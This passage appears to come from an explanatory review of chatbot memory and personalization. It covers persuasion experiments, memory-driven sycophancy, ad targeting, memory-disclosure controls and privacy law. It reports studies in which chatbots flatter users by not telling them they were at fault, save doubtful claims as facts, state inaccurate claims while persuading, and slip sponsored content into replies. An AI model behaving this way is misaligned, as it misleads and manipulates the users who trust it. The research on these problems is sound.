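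The models persuaded people mainly by supplying a lot of information. The number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between versions. Changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. With the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

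These studies conflict less than they appear to. Matz and colleagues mostly compared messages for different types of people, and Salvi and colleagues found a clear advantage only over human debaters. An advantage as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues measured would fall within the margin of error of a study with 150 debates per group. The subject may also matter, since a holiday ad can emphasize nightlife or ruins depending on the reader, while an argument about taxes leaves less room for tailoring. Conversation probably also narrows the gap between chatbots with and without a profile of the user, because both can answer the user's objections.

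The right kind of personal information might have a larger effect. In an earlier study, Hackenburg and Margetts found that tailoring political messages to demographic details did not help. The psychologists Teeny and Matz warned against concluding from this that AI cannot make personalized persuasion more effective, and Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024). Teeny and Matz think that tailoring to age or gender fails when the person doesn't care much about it, and that personality or moral values would work better. A chatbot's memory can also contain wishes and fears that no demographic survey would record, and none of these trials tested a persuader with a year of such notes.

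In the donation experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized appeals raised more money than generic ones in one of two studies. Appeals with the wrong personal details did worse than generic ones in both. A chatbot that uses false information about a user might therefore be less persuasive than one that uses no personal information.

### Advice against the experts

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested a chatbot's advice about an invented city, so that none of the 407 participants could have an opinion beforehand. They read that the city, Harborview, was planning flood barriers, and that experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget, then talked to an assistant running on GPT-5.4, which made prepared arguments against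 the experts' recommendation. Afterward they could change their decision.

The researchers varied how the assistant presented the arguments. In some versions it said it would explain them with comparisons from the participant's work or hobbies, and then did so. In some it was warm, with praise and emojis. The neutral, untailored version changed people's confidence in the experts the most. Tailoring and warmth each made the assistant less persuasive, but combining them reduced its persuasiveness less than either did alone.

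In every group, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat, and neither tailoring nor warmth detectably changed how many did so. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about AI followed the assistant more often but didn't trust it more. All four groups heard the same arguments from an AI, so the study can't show how many people would have changed their minds if a person had made them. The tailoring was also clumsy because the assistant announced it each time, and a chatbot that uses stored information without saying so might have a different effect.

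Yazan and colleagues also give a cautionary example from Lin and colleagues, who ran three experiments in which every chatbot personalized its political arguments. A later analysis identified personalization as the most effective strategy. But when Lin and colleagues added a group without personalization in a fourth experiment, the difference between the groups was not significant. Maya may likewise feel that a chatbot convinced her because it understood her, when the same argument might have convinced a stranger just as well.

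### Whether memory makes a chatbot more agreeable

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. A stored profile could increase it by giving the model more to agree with, and several experiments suggest that it does.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked 38 US college students to use a chatbot for their ordinary questions for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then wrote ten requests for advice based on posts in a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten cases, the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Each request ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?", and the researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user was at fault.

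Five models each received these requests without context, after a student's real conversations, and with a short memory profile that software had written from those conversations. The table shows how often each model was sycophantic without context and how many percentage points the context added.

| Model | Without context | Added by real conversations | Added by a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
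| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 12 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | 2 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | 4 | 16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a summary of the user had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. One possible reason is that the summary came with an instruction to personalize, which the models may have treated as an instruction to please. Llama also became more agreeable after conversations unrelated to the student, so a long context can make a model more agreeable even without personal details.

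The researchers also tested whether models slant political explanations toward the user's own views. Students rated how closely each explanation matched their politics. The match improved by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, but only when the model had correctly inferred their politics.

Jain and colleagues wrote the memory profiles with their own software, so ChatGPT or Gemini might behave differently with theirs. The models they tested are also old. GPT-5.1, the newest of them, was not more sycophantic with a profile, which suggests that developers can prevent the problem. But *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a later test of AI agents with memory, again found that existing memory systems often increase sycophancy.

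A chatbot with memory can also keep acting on a claim it agreed with in an earlier conversation. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, tested this with two personal agents, Hermes and OpenClaw, and 16 models. In each of their 1,600 tasks, a simulated user makes a doubtful claim in one chat. The researchers then wipe the conversation and ask three neutral questions in a new chat, so only the agent's own notes can carry the claim over. In one task, the user insists that throwing things away is never the right way to handle clutter, and the agent saves this as a preference. When the user later asks for a decluttering guide for a client, the agent tells the client to catalog and keep every item.

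When the agent had saved the claim, its later answers relied on it in 68.1% of cases, compared with 35.6% when it had not. Saving the claim may not explain the whole difference, because an agent that readily accepts a claim may be more likely both to save it and to repeat it. But the gap was still 28 percentage points when the researchers compared runs of the same task. In 38.8% of all runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for instance by turning a passing opinion into a settled fact. Chen and colleagues had similarly found that agents stored their own suggestions as facts about the user, even though the user had ignored them.

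Newer models accept fewer doubtful claims, but a claim that gets into their notes still has a large effect. With Hermes, GPT-5.5 relied on the claim in 70.8% of cases and the later GPT-6 Sol in 15.2%. Across the newest models in four families, the rate was 16.8% when the agent had not saved the claim and 40.8% when it had.

Suppose Maya tells her chatbot that her vegetarian diet must be making her tired, and it saves this as a fact. When she asks a month later why she is so tired, it may suggest iron-rich recipes without mentioning a doctor. She would probably take this as independent support for her theory. In a test with one model, taking a claim back in conversation lowered the rate of such answers only from 36.3% to 33.6%. Asking the chatbot to correct or delete the note lowered it to 30.3%, about the same as if the claim had never been saved. An instruction to treat all notes as unverified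 lowered it most, to 27.8%.

### Profit from the profile

In October 2025 Meta announced that, starting that December, it would use people's conversations with its AI features to choose the posts and ads they see on its platforms. It gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and later sees ads for hiking boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about topics such as health, religion or politics to choose ads. Jain and colleagues note that the Meta AI app also uses people's activity on Facebook and Instagram to tailor its replies.

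OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for free users and subscribers to its cheapest paid plan. It said it matched ads to the topic of the conversation and could use past chats, though users could turn this personalization off. It promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers would not see people's chats. Anthropic announced the same month that Claude would remain free of ads. Companies can change these terms, and outsiders have little way to check how closely companies follow them.

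Participants in Shi and colleagues' study quickly objected to a list of products with prices, but a recommendation in the middle of ordinary advice might be harder to recognize as an ad. Shi and colleagues also cite a 2025 report that some conversational search services were testing "sponsored follow-up questions" as ads.

The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers instructed chatbots to draw personal information out of users and then work sponsored content into their replies. With GPT-4o, 13% more participants reported being influenced than with a chatbot that showed no ads. That comparison can't show whether the personal information made the ads more effective, or whether anyone would have bought anything. The tailored ads for a weekend in Rome suggest that using personal information could help with some products,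 but the study found no reliable gain for sneakers.

### Warier, or easier to sway

The worry with the best experimental support is that a chatbot that knows the user will agree with them too readily, although this depends on the model. Companies acknowledge using chats to target advertising, but its effect on what people buy is largely unmeasured. Chatbots can change people's minds, but so far knowing the user seems to make them little more persuasive.

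A user who believes that a chatbot knows her may look harder for an ulterior motive. In Shi and colleagues' study, participants who recognized a reply as manipulative preferred the neutral alternative 82% of the time. Yazan and colleagues' assistant was also less persuasive when it openly referred to people's backgrounds, though just as many people followed its advice.

Warnings may not be enough to produce this caution. In one experiment with 471 people, Matz and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the ads to suit different personalities, and the tailoring worked about as well on them as on the others. People may also disbelieve a warning, as in the experiment on describing a chatbot's motives.

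The same belief could also make a user easier to sway. Shi and colleagues suggest that people who think a chatbot has intentions may extend to it the trust and empathy they would give a person. They also suggest that people who think it has no mind may resist its influence better but miss the subtler cues, because they assume it cannot manipulate them. Shi and colleagues did not test either idea. In the DeepMind trial, *Tailored to you*, memory itself did not make people feel closer to the chatbot, so any such effect may depend more on what users believe about the chatbot than on whether it remembers them.

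The belief that a chatbot knows its user probably does the most harm when the chatbot agrees with her. If Maya thinks a year of conversations has taught the chatbot what she is like, she will give its opinion of her quarrel with her sister more weight than a stranger's. But several of the models that Jain and colleagues tested were more likely to tell a user she had done nothing wrong when they had a profile of her, even if she was at fault. Maya could get a more useful opinion by asking in a temporary chat that doesn't use the chatbot's memories of her, and by describing the quarrel without saying which sister she is.

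## Studies of how to tell users what a chatbot has learned

Maya can get that second opinion only if she knows that temporary chats exist, that some of them use her memories, and that she has to choose the right kind before she starts typing. The product has to tell her this. System disclosure, meaning whatever a product shows users about what it stores, infers or uses, should replace a wrong theory with a better one, but it can mislead or alarm users instead. The word "temporary" may reassure her even though OpenAI still holds a copy of the chat. A long list of notes about her health may frighten her more than the risk warrants. Many people will also never open a help page.

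### What ChatGPT shows its users

ChatGPT users with memory on may have a memory summary, which OpenAI calls a high-level view of what ChatGPT may use. They can type a correction or highlight a passage and correct that. When a reply has drawn on personal information, a "Sources" list may appear below it, showing the past chat, saved note, file or email that contributed. This partly addresses the problem of the interviewee who could see when ChatGPT had updated a memory but not which memory it had used.

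Each of these controls could correct some of the beliefs that people expressed in interviews, and encourage others.

| Control | Belief it could correct | Belief it could create |
|---|---|---|
| Memory summary | The chatbot forgets everything, or has a private model of me. | This is all it knows about me. |
| Sources | It understood me, as a friend would. | Nothing else about me shaped this reply. |
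| "Don't mention this again" | I can't change what it brings up. | It has deleted the information. |
| Temporary chat | It will remember whatever I type. | It knows nothing about me here, and nobody keeps a copy. |
| Project-only memory | Everything I say goes into one memory. | What I say here stays private from the company. |

OpenAI warns that the summary may leave out details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary", or that come from sources it doesn't list individually. A user who finds nothing about her health in the summary can't tell whether ChatGPT has no such information or left it out. The list of sources may be incomplete too.

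"Don't mention this again" is probably the easiest control to misread, because it deletes nothing. If a user selects it and the chatbot never brings up the subject again, the user can't tell from the chatbot's behavior whether the information was deleted.

In 2024, OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* recommended temporary chats "for conversations without memory". Notebookcheck reported that temporary chats have been able to use existing memories since August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, users now choose "Personalized" or "Unpersonalized" before the first message and can't switch later. Someone who correctly learned in 2024 that temporary chats don't use memory could therefore be wrong today.

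Companies don't always announce changes to a chatbot's memory where users will notice. When ChatGPT began drawing on all of a user's past chats in April 2025, the closest thing to an official announcement the programmer Willison could find was a tweet (Willison, 2025, *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*).

Part of the difficulty is that a chatbot can use its memory in a chat without adding to it. ChatGPT does this in personalized temporary chats, and in locked chats until the user permanently unlocks them, after which it may use the whole conversation. In unpersonalized temporary chats, it does neither. People interviewed about their theories rarely distinguished between using memory and adding to it, and the terms "memory on" and "memory off" don't convey the difference.

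### When an explanation restores trust

Kizilcec (2016) took the idea for the experiment in *How Much Information?* from a university class in which some teaching assistants graded more harshly than others. The instructor calmed the students by promising to correct the grades statistically, but they were upset again when the instructor announced both the original and the adjusted grades.

The experiment involved 103 people in an online course who graded their own essays and one another's. Software combined the classmates' grades and adjusted them for harsh or unreliable graders. Kizilcec randomly assigned some people to see only their final grade, some to also read a short explanation of the adjustment, and some to see the explanation plus each classmate's grade and how the software had changed it. Everyone then answered four questions, and Kizilcec averaged each person's answers into a trust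 score from 0 to 6.

| What people saw | Trust when the grade was about as expected | Trust when it was lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Grade and explanation | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Grade, explanation and classmates' grades | 3.89 | 2.77 |

Among people who got a lower grade than they had given themselves, the explanation removed the gap in trust, but the additional figures brought it back. Kizilcec found no reliable effect on people whose grade matched their expectations, and concluded that designers should show neither too little information nor too much.

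That conclusion rests on about 17 people per cell of the table. The gap also closed partly because satisfied people gave lower ratings when they read the explanation, but Kizilcec treats this difference as no effect. The explanation presented the adjustment as a way to make grades fairer, so it was partly an argument for the system. The experiment also tested only one kind of additional detail. Someone who sees that the software has lowered the grades her classmates gave her may have a good reason to trust it less.

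Still, the experiment suggests that an explanation matters most to people with disappointing grades. The interviewees who were unpleasantly surprised by ChatGPT's memory resemble them, and a short account of why the product keeps notes might help them more than the notes alone. But while a short account may be enough for a grading system, users of a memory product also need to see the notes to correct them.

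*What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a pilot study by Yan, Fischer and Clos (2025) in which memory lowered people's opinion of a chatbot when they couldn't see what it remembered and improved their opinion when they could. This suggests showing users more of what a chatbot remembers, but the evidence is preliminary, and a better opinion of the chatbot doesn't show that people understood its memory better.

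Any disclosure may have only modest effects on trust. Gulati and Oliver argue that trust in chatbots depends less on transparency than on fluent language, a humanlike manner, consistent replies and ease of use. These could outweigh the effect of a small "Sources" label.

In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) surveyed 109 people about system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives the model before the user's first message. Respondents overwhelmingly wanted to know about these instructions and to have some control over them. These are stated wishes, though, and most of the ChatGPT users in *Personalization Double Binds* didn't know that their list of saved memories existed.

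System prompts can change a chatbot's manner without changing the information it has about the user. Neumann and colleagues describe how xAI edited the system prompt of its chatbot Grok several times in one week of July 2025. A user who noticed the difference could easily have thought that Grok was adjusting to her. A list of the memories behind a reply wouldn't correct that mistake, and most companies keep their system prompts confidential.

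### Memories that users can handle

Memory Sandbox, a 2023 system by Huang and colleagues, shows a chatbot's memories as objects on the screen. Users can edit a memory, delete it, or hide it so that the chatbot stops using it in the conversation. This might teach users more than a description would, because they could remove a fact and watch the replies change. It could also show them that the chatbot works from editable text and has not absorbed their lives. But Huang and colleagues presented the system in a three-page paper, and neither of the two later papers that describe it, by Xu and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, mentions a test with users.

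*Metaphors for Memory* (Kim, Famelis and Arawjo, 2026) compares the architecture of 14 memory systems and the operations that 15 offer. Most give users little control. Systems that can change their own memories usually do so without asking, and few systems keep a history of changes. Kim and colleagues also point out that memories stored by retraining the model would be nearly impossible to inspect later. If companies ever sell the private models that some users already imagine, they will find it much harder to show people what those models have learned.

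Kim and colleagues say designers mostly think of AI memory as a database, a human mind or a set of skills, and they propose seven less common metaphors. One is version control, the method programmers use to record who changed a file, when and why. In a chatbot's memory, such a record could show that "avoids gluten" began as the chatbot's suggestion and that Maya never agreed to it. Kim and colleagues also propose the personal diary, because people confide in chatbots as they would in a diary, so the software needs strict limits on what it shares.

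Users also form a theory of how a chatbot works from the metaphor its interface uses. If a chatbot calls its memory a diary, users might forget that the company holds it, because people expect a diary to be private. The researchers developed the metaphors in discussions among themselves over about three months and didn't test them on users, so nobody knows which would give people the most accurate understanding.

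### Deciding in advance what to forget

Xu and colleagues surveyed 146 American adults, who described 179 cases in which they had told a chatbot something and later wanted it to forget. The researchers sorted the cases into 15 categories. Some, such as health and religion, already get special protection in privacy law, but others, such as loneliness, low self-esteem or a conflict with a colleague, mostly don't. What people want forgotten also depends on context. The researchers give the example of someone who is happy for a chatbot to remember that they work in tech but not that they are looking for another job.

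They then built a prototype called FENCE. Before chatting, the user chooses which of the 15 categories to protect, and all start out selected. When a message falls into a protected category, a banner names the category and the product keeps the whole conversation out of memory. By default the conversation disappears after 24 hours. The user can make an exception for any chat.

Fifteen people tried FENCE and a version with ordinary memory controls, using an invented situation based on something each had once wanted a chatbot to forget. With the ordinary controls, only three found the memory page on their own. Seven told the chatbot to forget the information, as OpenAI had recommended in 2024 ("just tell it"), and two deleted the conversation. One participant, P10, asked the chatbot to forget a phone number and then tested it by asking for the number. The chatbot replied that it did not remember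 the number, which was still visible in the chat, and P10 said, "I don't believe it."

Twelve of the 15 participants found FENCE's handling of memory easier to understand than the ordinary version's, and the median trust rating rose from 3 to 4. Participants didn't find it reliably less tiring to use. They used the system in one session of about an hour while its designers watched. The researchers had chosen them because they had wanted a chatbot to forget something, which makes them the people most likely to welcome such a tool.

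The rise in trust also depended on a banner that participants could not fully check. The banner was accurate for the prototype, but a company could put the same words on a product that kept a copy elsewhere. Xu and colleagues deliberately left out training on chats, access by company staff and data breaches, so "kept out of the AI's memory" could give the same false reassurance as "temporary". They recommend that evidence of deletion come from a record kept by the system, because a chatbot's own account of what it has forgotten can be wrong.

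Automatic sorting makes mistakes too. On a test set of 1,300 messages, FENCE's model found 82% of the category labels that human judges assigned, and about a third of the labels it assigned were wrong. Even a correct label can lead to the wrong result. Participant P8 pointed out that a fictional character's trauma counts as sensitive, though a novelist would want the chatbot to remember it.

Xu and colleagues mention allergies as another exception, since someone may want a chatbot to remember her allergies but forget the rest of her health information. With FENCE's default settings, Maya's penicillin allergy would stay out of memory unless she intervened, but she would see a banner saying so and know to mention the allergy next time. With ordinary memory, she might never learn whether the chatbot had kept it.

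### Showing which memories a reply used

A list of stored facts doesn't show which of them affected a particular answer. According to *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey of the technology, users and developers still lacked tools to trace which memories a system had retrieved and how these had influenced its output. The Sources feature in ChatGPT now shows some of the memories retrieved, but not how they influenced the answer. Maya might see that ChatGPT used an email from her clinic without knowing what the reply would have been otherwise. A button that answered the same question again without memory would give her a better idea of the difference the email made.

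The largest test of showing users which memories an AI is using involved programmers. For *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 developers who worked with AI coding agents. Many kept files of standing instructions for the agent, but as the files grew, 11 of the 12 rarely read them in full and couldn't confirm which rules the agent was following. Ordinary chatbot users are unlikely to read a long memory page more carefully than these professionals read notes about their own work.

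MemoSync shows a developer which notes her AI agent has selected for each step, lets her change the selection, and reports whether the result followed them. The agent can propose new notes, but the developer reviews them and decides whether each applies to one session, one project or all her work. In an experiment, 132 people built two software projects over several sessions with MemoSync, with automatic memory like ChatGPT's, or with a fixed file of instructions. Those using MemoSync did significantly better on the tasks. On average, they also understood the agent's memory most accurately, mainly because they knew better what it contained. They checked and corrected the memory far more often than the others without reporting a heavier workload. Nine developers then used MemoSync on their own projects for a week and fitted it into their normal work.

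This is good evidence that people can form an accurate theory of a system's memory when they can see it working and act on it. FeedVis showed participants some of how Facebook's feed worked, and they formed theories quickly but had no way to check them. It is less clear whether the result applies to conversations about a marriage or an illness. A programmer who corrects a note gets a working program, but Maya may not notice that an outdated note has changed a reply. The study was also about understanding and performance, so it doesn't show whether people trusted the agent more.

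OpenAI's project-only memory uses a similar boundary without the constant checking. Chats inside a project can draw on one another but not on chats outside it, and outside chats can't draw on them. That would suit the ChatGPT users who liked it to remember a project but not to remember them. It also gives people the simple rule that what they say in a project stays there. The rule covers memory but not whether OpenAI trains on the chats. OpenAI's help page gives no evidence that users do or don't understand the difference.

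### Whether a companion should mention what it remembers

A chatbot also discloses its memory whenever it brings up something the user once told it. Users of companion apps disagree about when and how it should. In the interviews by Guo and colleagues, P4 wanted to be asked each time: "I would find it more acceptable if he asked me before using them." P1 wanted to open the companion's memory and mark entries as outdated or wrong. P2 enjoyed explicit reminders of a shared past if they included specific details, whereas P7 liked a character to show that he remembered without saying so.

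These wishes can conflict. Asking "May I bring up your breakup?" already brings it up. If a companion uses its memory silently, the conversation flows more naturally, but the user gets no sign that the software has kept something and no chance to correct it. A label below the reply might inform her without interrupting the character, though it could still spoil a role-play.

Guo and colleagues used the interviews to write instructions for a model. For each remembered detail, the model should check whether it is still true, whether the user permits its use, whether it adds anything, why it belongs in the conversation now, and how much it shows about the user. The model then ignores the detail, uses it without mentioning it, mentions it, or asks the user first.

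No users have judged the results. Two language models compared 400 pairs of replies written with and without the full instructions. One model preferred the replies written with the instructions in 36.5% of pairs and those written without them in 21.3%. For the other model, the figures were 50.8% and 28.0%. The two models agreed on only 55% of the pairs. A follow-up suggested that part of the advantage came from general advice on conversation that was also in the instructions.

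Tact also had a drawback. In one test, a user was losing sleep over "that thing", which the companion knew could be either a delayed project or a lease. With the instructions, it asked the user to explain without guessing, while without them it named both worries and asked which one the user meant. Both judges preferred the reply that named the worries.

### What the law requires

Most legal disclosure duties for chatbots concern whether users know they are talking to a machine. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies to make this clear from August 2026 unless it is obvious. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires a notice at the start and a reminder at least every three hours in a long conversation. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a notice when a reasonable person could mistake the companion for a human,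 and regular reminders for users the company knows are minors.

New York's law comes closest to addressing memory, because it defines an AI companion partly as software that retains information from earlier sessions to personalize the conversation. But the notice it requires tells users only that they aren't talking to a human, which Maya already knows.

Data-protection law goes further because it covers the stored information itself. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, as the donors in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* did. Guidance from the European Data Protection Board includes inferences in this right, so it should cover a chatbot's note that a user fears failure, even if she never said so. People can also have errors corrected and, in many cases, data deleted, but they have to request it. The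 copy might show what ChatGPT had inferred about a user when she asked for it, but it wouldn't explain why a later reply recommended one restaurant over another.

Xu and colleagues see the same gap. The regulation requires companies to collect no more data than they need and to protect it by default, but it doesn't specify how a chatbot should turn a conversation into lasting memory or show users that it has done so. The researchers want rules that would require companies to distinguish what they use for the current reply from what they keep, state the default, give users a lasting way to change it, and make important changes visible. The last requirement would cover a change like the one in August 2026, when temporary chats gained access to users' memories.
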